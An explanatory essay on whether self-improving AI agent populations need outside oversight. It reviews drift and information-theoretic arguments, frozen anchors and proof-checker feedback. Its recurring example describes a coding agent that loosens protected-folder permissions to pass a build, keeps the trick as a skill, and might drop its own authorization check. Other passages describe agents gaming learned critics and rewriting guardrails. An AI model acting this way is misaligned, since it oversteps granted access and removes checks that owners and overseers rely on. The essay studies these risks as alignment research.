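# Do Self-Improving AI Populations Need External Oversight?

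## Self-improving AI populations and the kinds of outside oversight

A self-improving AI population is a group of AI agents whose outputs and interactions change how they later behave. An agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps using memory and tools. It can search files, run code, and write notes to read later. Developers build these populations because agents that set their own exercises and learn from their own results need much less human labour than models that learn from human examples.

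The saving in labour also creates the safety problem. Alignment, the agreement between what the agents do and what humans intend or value, normally comes from people, who choose the training data and correct what goes wrong. A population that takes over this work might keep its initial alignment, or might lose it without continued correction from outside. Researchers disagree about which, partly because they mean different things by "outside".

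### One round of self-improvement

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides a round into five steps: execution, feedback, proposal, selection and commitment. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates these steps well, in which a coding agent gets around a permission check and keeps the trick.

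Suppose an agent has the task of making a failing software build pass, set either by a user or by the agent itself as practice. During execution, the agent finds that the build script cannot write to a protected folder, so it loosens the folder's permissions and runs the script again. The build passes, so the feedback is good. The agent now proposes changes to itself. Its candidates include a reusable skill, which is an instruction to loosen permissions whenever a build stops on a write error, and a reminder to ask the folder's owner for access. If the selection rule counts only finished tasks, it favors the skill, since asking takes time and the owner sometimes refuses. At commitment, the agent writes the skill into its library, and from then on it loosens permissions in other projects too, including some where somebody locked the folder for a good reason. Chen and colleagues give the selection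 step two separate inputs, an estimate of usefulness and a check on authorization, because success on one task does not authorize a change for wider use.

If the agent had fixed the build and kept nothing, Gong and colleagues would call the change *local improvement*, because it ends with the episode. Saving the skill makes the change *persistent adaptation*, because later tasks inherit it. *Recursive development* goes further and alters the procedures that produce, judge or admit future changes. The coding agent would be doing this if it rewrote its own selection step to drop the authorization check.

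Many current systems stop at persistent adaptation. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a deliberately simple example, a simulated robot that can rewrite only the text its language model reads, while the model's weights stay frozen. The robot improved across tasks. It also adopted one change to its own method of improving, but repeated runs did not settle whether the change helped, and the experiments did not show a verified recursive gain.

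Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list four parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow. They tested systems that change each part. In Absolute Zero, one model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts. SE-Agent distils strategies from past software repairs into memory. Other agents save the scripts they write as tools for later tasks, and AFlow searches through alternative workflows written as code. The permission trick could persist as a remembered success, a saved script, or a workflow with no approval step. If the agent were trained on its own successful sessions, the trick could also become a tendency in the weights, where nobody can simply delete it. Shao and colleagues call such harmful or unintended changes *misevolution*.

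*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a frozen model plus the changeable code around it, and warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence that improvement will level off predictably.

### Copying, imitation and competition

In a population, a skill can spread beyond the agent that invented it, most directly by copying. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which two parent agents pool their code changes, execution logs and test results in each round, and each writes its successor after reading the pool. The system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, compared with 56.7% for a system whose lineages could not read one another's experience. A new version joins the archive of possible parents if it compiles and shows basic coding ability, so a habit of loosening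 permissions would not keep it out.

Agents can imitate each other without exchanging code. On Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, they read what others have written and adopt the same habits. Designers also use imitation deliberately. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a method that condenses the experience of a whole population into a summary that guides further changes.

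Competition then determines which habits last. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that developers and users put agents under selection pressure by discarding weak performers, and that ideas can undergo selection too. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) models the conflict between this pressure and alignment in an economy of farming agents. Agents that give more to humans have less to spend on acquiring farms, so they spread more slowly. Chassang therefore treats alignment as a property of the group. If one agent starts behaving badly, the others may still restrain it, for instance by refusing to trade with it, but a group of agents that all started out well-behaved may still become selfish.

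### What counts as outside

Weng and colleagues describe their agents as improving without human intervention, and nobody does step in between rounds. But the scores that help to pick the parents come from a benchmark whose tasks people checked by hand. Whether this loop has outside input depends on what "outside input" means, and people use the term in at least five ways.

*Fresh human judgement* is a person looking at what the agents have just done and approving or rejecting it. It is the slowest and most expensive of the five inputs, and the only one that can provide a human opinion on something nobody foresaw.

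*Fresh data* means new text, records or problems from outside the population. A population can receive them without anyone judging its agents. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) caution that even a large body of real data corrects little if it repeats what the model already represents.

*Environment feedback* comes from a physical or software setting that reacts to what an agent does. The simulated robot, for example, keeps a change only after a trial in a physics simulator. Such feedback is hard to dispute, but it often shows only what happened, not whether anyone wanted it to happen. The passing build was true feedback from outside the model, yet it made the permission trick look good.

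A *fixed test* is one that the agents cannot alter. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a strict version, a sealed audit that runs the current program and its proposed replacement on hidden cases and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. No human or supervising model takes part while the audit runs.

*A frozen anchor* is an unchangeable copy of an earlier model, rule or test that stays in the system for comparison. It can hold the population only to standards based on what its makers knew at the start.

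These meanings conflict most sharply over proof checkers, programs that accept or reject a mathematical proof. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, defines a closed system as one with no inputs or outputs, and places the proof checker inside it. Only an observer is outside the system, and the observer's assessment never reaches the agent. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, count the same checker as an external signal, because the model's current state does not determine the checker's verdicts. So when Schaul argues that a closed system can improve itself and Li and colleagues argue that a closed loop cannot, they may well be describing the same machine. Zenil and colleagues use the terms as Li and colleagues do, and distinguish autonomy from closure. In their account, a system can run without people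 and still be open, as long as something independent of its current beliefs can prove it wrong.

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that isolated agent societies lose their alignment. They propose human review, hard-coded rules, outside data, and periodic comparison with the original model as remedies, so they would accept these as breaks in the isolation. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies loops in which a verifier, itself part of the loop, must approve every update. General guarantees are possible there only if the designer limits both the proposals and the amount of evaluation.

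The positions draw the line as follows (a dash marks an input that the argument leaves aside):

| Position | Fresh human judgement | Fresh data | Environment feedback | Fixed test | Frozen anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated societies lose alignment (Wang and colleagues) | outside | outside | outside if it bears on safety | outside | outside |
| Improvement needs an independent signal (Li and colleagues; Zenil and colleagues) | outside | outside | outside | outside | outside |
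| A closed system can supply its own feedback (Schaul) | outside | outside | inside if simulated | inside | inside |
| A verifier gates each update (*The Self-Improvement Problem*) | – | – | – | inside | – |
| A sealed audit gates each update (Guo and colleagues) | outside, not required | – | inside if the agent picks the test cases | outside if sealed | – |
| Agents police one another (Chassang) | outside, absent after the start | – | inside | – | inside, and open to revision |

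Whether a population counts as isolated can depend on what is included in its state. Wang and colleagues call a population isolated when human safety standards affect its next state only through its present state. Suppose a population keeps a frozen anchor, which is a copy of its original, well-behaved model, and checks every update against it. The population is still isolated if the copy counts as part of its present state, though it now carries a record of its starting values that does not fade. Otherwise, it is receiving correction from outside.

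### Measuring drift and information

To say how far a population has drifted, Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They compare two distributions over everything the agents might write. The *safety reference*, written $\pi^*$, is an ideal distribution that gives each possible output the weight it should have under human safety standards. Nobody can write it down; it is a fixed point for the mathematics. The other distribution, $P$, is a weighted average over the outputs of all the agents. The divergence is

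$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|P)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\log_2\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P(z)},$$

where the sum runs over all outputs $z$ and the result is in bits.

Outputs can be sorted into two classes, safe and unsafe. If the reference puts 99% of its weight on safe outputs and the population puts 90%, the divergence is $0.99\log_2(0.99/0.90)+0.01\log_2(0.01/0.10)$, or about 0.10 bits. It rises to about 0.92 bits if the population's safe share falls to 50%, and it is zero if the two distributions match.

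The measure doesn't show how misbehavior is distributed across agents. A population in which every agent misbehaves one time in ten scores the same 0.10 bits as one in which nine agents never misbehave and the tenth always does, though an overseer would want to treat the two very differently. The two-class figure is also only a lower bound on the divergence over the full range of outputs. That full divergence also grows when agents drop most of the acceptable answers and repeat a few of them, which may make them dull without making them dangerous, so a rising divergence doesn't necessarily mean a rising rate of harm.

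*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing tells about another. In an example adapted from Zenil and colleagues, a coin is hidden at random under one of four cups. Locating it takes 2 bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone lifts two cups. Half the time they find the coin, and no uncertainty remains. The other half, the coin is under one of the two remaining cups, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so lifting two cups provides 1.5 bits of information about the coin. Copying, summarising or rearranging notes on those two cups can't raise that amount; learning more requires lifting another cup. In the argument about isolated populations, the coin stands for human safety standards and the notes for whatever the agents have retained about them.

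### Necessary, sufficient, and how little

Whether self-improving populations need external oversight is three questions. One is whether outside input is *necessary* to keep a population aligned. The answer can change with the definition of "outside", since some authors count a proof checker or a frozen anchor as outside help and others treat it as a normal part of the system.

Another question is whether outside input is *sufficient*, which depends partly on what the input is about. In the mathematics of Li and colleagues, an outside signal can add only the information about the target that the system does not already have. Their target is the task. The condition is harder to meet if the target is human values, because a signal can carry a lot of information about whether code runs and none about whether anyone allowed the change.

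The last question is how little outside signal is enough. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that nobody has established the minimum rate that sustains improvement. Guo and colleagues study the question experimentally, with their single bit per proposed change. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each round mixes some share of outside reference data into the system's own distribution. If the share shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of its original size after 99 rounds, when the outside share is also about 1%, and keeps falling towards zero. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains permanently. The result in this model depends on the total correction over time, so a small share can be enough if it does not shrink too quickly. The model assumes that the outside data match the target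 exactly, but nobody has such data for human values.

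## The case that isolated agent societies lose their alignment

In the mixing model of Zenil and colleagues, a small share of outside data can be enough if it does not shrink too quickly. Wang and colleagues consider a population that gets no outside data. In February 2026 they argued that no agent society can combine *continuous self-evolution*, *complete isolation* and *safety invariance*, which they call the *self-evolution trilemma*. Continuous self-evolution means that the agents keep learning from their own interactions. Complete isolation rules out human annotation and every other intervention after the start. Safety invariance means that the agents stay aligned with human values throughout.

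Suppose a population starts with good habits, including a firm refusal to help anyone make a poison, and spends its time setting itself coding exercises. No agent asks about poisons, so the records the agents learn from contain almost no refusals. Each round of training adjusts the agents for coding, and nothing in the data restores the habit of refusing as it weakens. The habit can fade even though nobody attacks the system or teaches it anything bad. An overseer could notice this and add examples of refusals, but an isolated population has no overseer.

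### The information argument

In the proof, each agent is a probability distribution over all possible strings of text. The state of the society at round $t$, written $\Theta_t$, consists of the weights of all its agents. The safety reference $\pi^*$ puts nearly all of its probability on a set of safe outputs.

In each round, the society pools its agents' outputs. An internal filter may discard some of them, as long as its choices depend only on the current state. The society then draws $N$ samples from the rest, and every agent refits itself to those samples alone by choosing the weights that make them most probable.

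Isolation, as Wang and colleagues define it, makes the next state independent of $\pi^*$ once the present state is known. An observer who already knew every weight in the society would predict its next state no better for also knowing what humans want. The history of the society therefore forms a chain, in which $D_t$ stands for the samples that produce state $\Theta_t$:

$$\pi^*\to\Theta_0\to D_1\to\Theta_1\to D_2\to\Theta_2\to\cdots$$

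Human standards come in at the first arrow, when the developers train the original agents, and never again. For any chain of this kind a standard result, the *data processing inequality*, gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Mutual information requires something to be uncertain about, so $\pi^*$ here has to be one of many standards that humans might have held, just as the coin in the earlier example might have been under any of four cups. As with the notes on the cups, reworking what the agents already hold can lose information but cannot add any.

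This part of the argument is sound for any isolated system, however capable it becomes. It shows a limit on what the society can know about human standards. To show that the society gets worse, Wang and colleagues need a further argument, about sampling.

### The sampling argument

If a behaviour makes up a share $P$ of what the society would produce, the chance that it is missing from all $N$ samples is $(1-P)^N$. With $N=1{,}000$, a behaviour with a share of 0.001 appears once per round on average but is missing from about 37% of rounds, while one with a share of 0.01 is missing from about one round in 23,000. The danger is therefore confined to behaviours with a share of around $1/N$ or less. Refusals could easily be that rare in a population that sets itself coding exercises, even if its agents would reliably refuse harmful requests.

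Training gives no direct support to a behaviour that is missing from the samples, but it does not follow that the behaviour declines. Wang and colleagues assume the decline, in a premise that they call *locality of maintenance*. Take a set of outputs $A$ and its neighbourhood $\mathcal N(A)$, which contains the outputs similar enough to $A$ that training on them would help to keep $A$ going. If a round's samples include nothing from the neighbourhood, the premise is that

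$$\mathbb E\left[P_{t+1}(A)\mid\Theta_t,\;D_{t+1}\cap\mathcal N(A)=\varnothing\right]\le(1-\eta)\,P_t(A)+r_N,$$

where $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 and $r_N$ is a remainder. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the remainder is negligible, ten missed rounds in a row reduce a share of 0.001 to about 0.00035. At that level the behaviour is missing from about 71% of rounds instead of 37%, so each loss makes the next one likelier.

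The main theorem applies only once this process is under way, when a safe region has substantial weight in $\pi^*$ but its whole neighbourhood has dropped to a share of about $1/N$ in the society. As the region shrinks, its weight moves either to unsafe outputs, which makes the society less safe in the ordinary sense, or to other safe outputs, which leaves the society repeating an ever smaller selection of the acceptable answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the divergence from $\pi^*$ grows in both cases.

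To measure the leak into unsafe outputs, they sort everything into two classes. With $p$ for the safe share in $\pi^*$ and $q$ for the safe share in the society,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|P_t)\ge p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose $\pi^*$ assigns probability 0.99 to safe outputs and the society assigns 0.95. The bound is $0.99\ln(0.99/0.95)+0.01\ln(0.01/0.05)$, or about 0.025 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the society's probability falls to 0.80, the bound rises to about 0.18 nats.

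### An isolated society that forgets nothing

The data processing inequality permits the information to fall, but it also permits the information to stay the same. A frozen anchor is enough to keep it the same. If the society stores a copy of its first state, $\Theta_0$, and the copy counts as part of the society, the state at round $t$ is the pair $(\Theta_0,W_t)$, where $W_t$ stands for the working agents. Anyone who has the pair has $\Theta_0$, so the pair holds at least as much information about $\pi^*$ as the first state did. By the inequality it cannot hold more. Hence

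$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_0,W_t)=I(\pi^*;\Theta_0)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The society has lost no information about human standards, even though it has received nothing from outside and its working agents may have changed completely. This is a direct counterexample to Wang and colleagues' concluding claim that such information inevitably decays in a closed loop.

The society can also use the frozen anchor, its original model, to screen each round's pool of outputs. Suppose the safe share has fallen to 0.80, and each screening removes half of the unsafe outputs and none of the safe ones. Ignoring sampling noise, the ratio of safe to unsafe outputs doubles every round, rising from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1 after five rounds. The safe share is then over 99%.

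The proof's update rule refits every agent in every round, so a defender could object that it leaves no room for a model that never changes. But then the loss comes from discarding every earlier version, and a designer can keep earlier versions without ending the isolation.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) recorded the activity of the internal features that cause a model to refuse harmful requests, then penalised changes to that activity during later training. They tested this on two self-training methods, one of which uses no external data. Without the penalty, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to around 70–75% in 500 training steps, which is the sort of erosion that Wang and colleagues predict. Models trained with the penalty kept more of their refusals and lost little capability, which shows that a record made before self-training starts can counteract the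 erosion.

### Losses in both directions

Even without an anchor, it is unclear why sampling should harm safety in particular. In the simplest case, neutral resampling, there is no filter and agents copy the frequencies in their samples exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that such a learner reproduces the Wright–Fisher process, the standard population genetics model of how gene variants become more or less common by chance when none has an advantage.

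*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the process to a body of text that language models keep regenerating. The chance that a word goes missing is again $(1-P)^N$. But Riis also proves that a rare word's expected share does not change from one round to the next, so there is "no systematic force driving any word toward extinction".

Both statements can be true, as the numbers above show. A behaviour with a share of 0.001 vanishes in 37% of rounds. In the other 63%, its share rises to about 0.0016 on average, which keeps the overall average at 0.001. After ten rounds it has disappeared for good in about 84% of runs, but in the rest its share has grown about sixfold on average.

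The main gap in the proof is that the locality premise covers only the rounds in which a behaviour is missing. Proving a systematic decline would also require a limit on what the behaviour gains in the rounds in which it appears, and Wang and colleagues do not supply one. Under neutral resampling, the expected gains exactly cancel the expected losses, so the behaviour's frequency is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Variety can still run out, even though no particular behaviour tends to decline. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) uses the theory of martingales to analyse the collapse.

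Rare unsafe behaviours disappear in the same way as rare safe ones. If one output in a thousand leaks a password, the society has a 37% chance of losing that behaviour in the next round, and copying cannot bring it back. Neutral resampling eventually leaves only copies of a single output, and the chance that this output is safe equals the share of outputs that were safe at the start. A society that begins 95% safe therefore ends with a safe output in 95% of runs and an unsafe one in 5%. It is useless by then because it only repeats that output, but the expected rate of unsafe outputs is still 5%.

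The loss of diversity also depends on $N$, the number of samples per round, staying fixed. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and show that a round of neutral resampling removes $1/N$ of it on average. With 1,000 samples per round, half the diversity is gone after about 693 rounds. But an isolated society can draw more samples each round. If it draws 1,000 in the first round, 4,000 in the second, 9,000 in the third and so on, the same formula gives a total expected loss of less than 0.2%, however long the society runs.

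Safety declines on average only if something favours unsafe behaviour, and self-improvement may well do so. The coding agent that loosened folder permissions kept the trick because it helped finish tasks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that isolated agents put efficiency and agreement with one another ahead of safety constraints. That is plausible, but it concerns what the loop rewards, and a loop with plenty of outside data could reward the same things. Selection can also prevent decline. In the model that Riis studies, a filter that passes on what the agents already tend to write flattens the text over time, while one that rewards quality or correctness can preserve its deeper structure indefinitely.

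### Learners that do not copy exactly

Real networks do not copy their training data exactly, which affects the locality premise. Gilestro ran several kinds of network through the same generational loop. Two networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher process predicts. A network that generates images of handwritten digits concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Without new real data, it went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

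The image network behaves much as Wang and colleagues assume, but in the sequence networks an item missing from the samples can gain probability. A large enough remainder $r_N$ could account for such gains, but the premise would then no longer guarantee a decline. Much also depends on how widely a model generalises. If practice at refusing one sort of dangerous request helps maintain refusals of all the others, the neighbourhood of any single refusal is large, and samples will seldom miss that neighbourhood entirely.

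Spreading can also reduce safety, and adding this effect may be the best way to repair the argument. Suppose that in every round 1% of a society's probability moves to outputs that its training data never supported, and that only half of those outputs are safe. A society that starts at 99% safe would be about 68% safe after 100 rounds. Safety declines because the society does not yet produce every unsafe output it could, so random errors do more harm than good. However, the proof does not include this step, and Gilestro's experiments with these networks used artificial sequences and digits, so they do not show how often training errors lead a language model to behave unsafely.

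The proof also makes little use of the fact that it describes a society. Because every agent refits to the same $N$ samples, the group has no more memory than a single agent. If ten agents each drew their own 1,000 samples, the chance that all ten would miss a behaviour with a share of 0.001 would be about one in 22,000, and an agent that still had the behaviour could pass it back to the others. Gilestro finds that having several parents does protect rare items in this way, but that the benefit disappears if their successor learns from an average of their outputs, as the agents in the proof do.

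Isolation clearly affects drift in one way, by ruling out a remedy that needs only a few real samples. In Gilestro's model, one real sample per round keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95%, even if the society's own training set is enormous. The effect depends on the number of real samples, whereas in the mixing model of Zenil and colleagues, which leaves out sampling noise, it depends on their share of the data. Preserving a particular rare behaviour takes many more real samples. If it occurs in one real sample in 10,000, a round needs about 10,000 real samples for even a 63% chance of including it at least once.

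It helps to choose which real data to use. When Gilestro used a fixed amount of real data on one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount covered ten topics evenly. If an overseer wants to preserve refusals, a few examples of refusals should therefore work better than a lot of ordinary text.

### Divergence and harm

Even a proof that the divergence must grow would not settle whether the society becomes dangerous. The divergence from $\pi^*$ penalises a society for lacking anything that $\pi^*$ includes, and if $\pi^*$ allows a few unsafe outputs, it penalises a society for lacking those. The two-class bound shows the effect when $\pi^*$ puts 0.99 on safe outputs:

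| Society's safe share | Society's unsafe share | Lower bound on divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.014 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.036 |
| 1 | none | infinite |

A society that misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs gets a worse score than one that misbehaves once in 20, and a society that never misbehaves gets the worst score possible.

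An easy fix for this fault is to have $\pi^*$ give unsafe outputs zero weight. The bound then becomes $-\ln q$, which is zero for a perfectly safe society, about 0.05 nats at a safe share of 0.95 and about 0.22 at 0.80. But the full divergence still does not measure harm, because it is infinite for a society that answers everything with the same polite refusal whenever the reference allows a second answer.

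Chance alone can also raise the divergence. With the original reference, suppose a society's safe share moves from 0.95 to either 0.93 or 0.97, with equal probability. The expected share stays the same, but the average of the bound rises from 0.0247 to 0.0258 nats because the curve is steeper at lower safe shares. The same reasoning applies to the full divergence, so neutral resampling can never lower its expected value. Wang and colleagues could therefore show that a neutral loop tends to move away from $\pi^*$ even if the society's expected rate of harm never changes.

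### Entropy and the word "inevitable"

Wang and colleagues describe safety as an ordered, low-entropy state and compare its loss to the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated physical system does not decrease. No step of their proof depends on this analogy, and it fits the mathematics badly. In information theory, entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, so a society that repeats one sentence has zero entropy. Neutral resampling makes outputs more repetitive and lowers their entropy on average. Yet Wang and colleagues count repetition among the failures they saw on Moltbook and liken it to heat death, which in physics is a state of maximum entropy. Zenil and colleagues point out that a neutral loop cannot lose a fixed amount of entropy in every round, since a society close to a single output has almost none left.

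Wang and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. Their abstract calls the erosion of safety "inevitable" and the combination of the three properties "impossible". The corollary that completes the proof says only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation, provided that parts of the safe set have already fallen to a share of about $1/N$. Even the corollary predicts a leak into unsafe outputs only if the missing limit on gains is added. The introduction makes a more modest claim, that safety "cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity" in such systems, which the frozen-anchor and neutral-drift objections do not affect. Safety declined over twenty rounds in their experiments, but these results bear more on the modest claim than on the theorem, because the agents learned by reinforcement learning or from shared memories and did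 not follow the update rule in the proof.

### What a defender can reply

Published criticism of Wang and colleagues' proof is hard to find. The objections above rest mainly on work about recursive training in general, and some of them have good answers.

One objection to the frozen anchor is that a society can keep information without using it. It could store its original model in an encrypted file and never open it, which would preserve the information without improving the agents' behaviour. Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish the information in a dataset from the part that a system with limited computing power can extract. An anchor helps only if it takes part in decisions and can still interpret what its much-changed successors are doing.

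The agents must also be unable to alter it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an argument that any control inside a running agent is within reach of whatever influences the agent, so an agent with enough access to its own software could rewrite its guardrails. In a population that edits its own code, labelling a file "frozen" would not protect it, so the designers would need something like write-protected hardware. They could install it before the start, so this difficulty is practical and does not refute the counterexample.

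The distinction between keeping information and using it also weakens the original argument. If stored information does not determine how agents behave, losing some of it may not make them behave worse, so the data processing inequality alone cannot show that an isolated society becomes less safe.

A better answer is that the anchor may not cover new situations. Suppose a population begins with 100 kinds of situation. In each, people would either allow or forbid a certain action, and the original model always knows which. The agents then invent tools that create 100 more kinds. The original model's knowledge carries over to 40 of these, but for the other 60 it can only guess between the two answers. The anchor has not got worse, but the population now gets about 30 of its 200 kinds of situation wrong. Thinking for longer will not help with those 60, and the agents keep creating new kinds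 of situation that the anchor may not cover.

This answer uses the data processing inequality better than the original argument does, because it holds even if information about human standards never decays. It relies only on the inequality's ceiling on that information, which is certain, and on the assumption that self-improvement takes agents into situations for which their starting knowledge is insufficient. How often that happens depends on how well the original values generalise, which the proof does not address.

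An anchor could forbid every action that it does not cover. The population would then stay safe but leave many of its discoveries unused. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a design for software that coordinates AI agents, instead keeps the profiles of the judges that evaluate the agents' work fixed unless a human approves a change. This lets the standard keep up with new situations, but the system is no longer isolated.

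The case holds only conditionally. A population will tend to lose its rarer safe behaviours if it retrains on a fixed number of samples of its own output, keeps no earlier version to consult, and has nothing in its loop that favours safe behaviour. Whether unsafe behaviours replace them depends on what the loop rewards and which behaviours its errors affect. Designers can avoid this outcome without external oversight, for example by building in an anchor that screens each round of retraining.

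If a population keeps entering situations for which its initial state held no information about human standards, no design can remove its need for outside input. It can hold back or guess, but it can only learn what people would want in those situations from an outside signal.

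## The case that a closed loop can supply its own feedback

An isolated population cannot learn what people would want in situations that its starting state does not cover, but it may still learn much else. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if its feedback is informative and matches an outside observer's preferences, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough memory and computing power.

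### Feedback, coverage and scale

The observer can watch the agent work or test a copy of it. The agent never receives the result, so all its feedback has to come from stand-ins inside the system, such as a reward function or a model trained as a critic. Schaul calls these stand-ins *proxies*. The designers choose them before the system starts and cannot repair them later.

The loop therefore depends heavily on its proxies being accurate. Schaul writes that behaviour can self-correct given feedback, "but not feedback itself". A reinforcement learning agent tries things and repeats what earns a reward, which is a good way to fix its own mistakes. For example, a chess program that plays a bad opening loses and tries another. But if the scoring program counts stalemates as wins, the chess program will learn to force stalemates, and more practice will only make it better at forcing them.

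Good feedback helps only if the agent also has coverage, meaning that it tries a wide enough range of behaviour. A critic might rank the best answer above every other, but the agent can't learn from that ranking if it never produces the answer. A self-improving agent also chooses its own experience, so it can drift into practising an ever narrower range of things. Its designers have to build in a tendency to explore, without giving the agent the observer's test tasks.

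Schaul spends the least time on scale, since computing power keeps growing and reinforcement learning has usually worked when researchers supplied enough of it. Schaul presents the conditions as sufficient for mastery in the abstract but derives them only as necessary in the paper. The claim that they are sufficient relies on past successes with well-defined problems, many of them games, rather than on a proof. The conditions are most useful as a list of the places where a closed loop can fail.

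### A loop that proves theorems

Schaul's main example is a system whose observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how often prime numbers occur. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The closed system also contains a proof checker such as Lean, a collection $C$ of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection $L$ for lemmas, which are intermediate results used in longer proofs. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in $C$.

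Suppose that one theorem in $C$ needs three lemmas, and that the agent has a one in a hundred chance of proving any given lemma on each attempt. If it has to prove all three in a single attempt, its chance is one in a million. If it can save each lemma in $L$ once it is proved, it needs about 300 attempts on average. This improvement comes from saving earlier work and requires no outside input. The agent may also learn to write lemmas that are useful in many proofs, which would let it prove more of $C$. In Schaul's story, the verified results eventually include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

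The agent earns points only for statements in $C$. If it could also earn them for statements it made up, it could collect points indefinitely by proving trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The checker would accept these proofs because it tests only whether a proof is valid. The designers determine which proofs are worth finding by choosing $C$.

A proof checker has a great advantage over a critic that learned its standards from examples, because the learned critic's approval means less as an agent gets better at searching for its mistakes. Suppose the critic wrongly approves one bad proof in 1,000. An agent that submits a single bad proof will almost certainly fail, but an agent that submits 10,000 will get about ten through. If it then trains on its successes, it learns to write more proofs like those ten.

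A proof checker applies the same rules of logic to every step, however strange the proof and whoever wrote it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics. If the rules are sound and the program follows them correctly, it never approves an invalid proof, so an agent gains nothing by submitting ten billion invalid proofs instead of one.

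A proof checker may itself have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the arrival of powerful AI models in 2026 led to a spate of newly found bugs in other checkers and in Lean's kernel, the small core program that has to approve every proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without instructions to do so. Still, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and Breitner built one, con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. A system sealed before these repairs would have kept any bugs it started with, and an agent rewarded for passing the checker would have had a reason to find them. Even in formal proof, then, people had to correct the feedback from outside.

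A checker also cannot verify that a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is a whole number of 3 or more. A short Lean version looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. The opposite mistake, a statement that is true but weaker than the intended one, is more dangerous because a proof of it will pass. The post also discusses 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

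In Schaul's system, the designers have to get the statements in $C$ right before it starts. The agent's own lemmas need less care, because a badly phrased lemma may be useless but cannot make an invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis pass.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean code than humans have ever written.

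The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the individual checks. In one of them, Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files. This part of Schaul's example has held up very well, since the checker could verify a proof far too long for any human referee.

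The search for the proof, however, was not closed in Schaul's sense. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. Ideas also came from another company, since Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. Claude's earlier attempt on the hypothesis, described by Anthropic in August 2026, produced only a partial result, which Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined.

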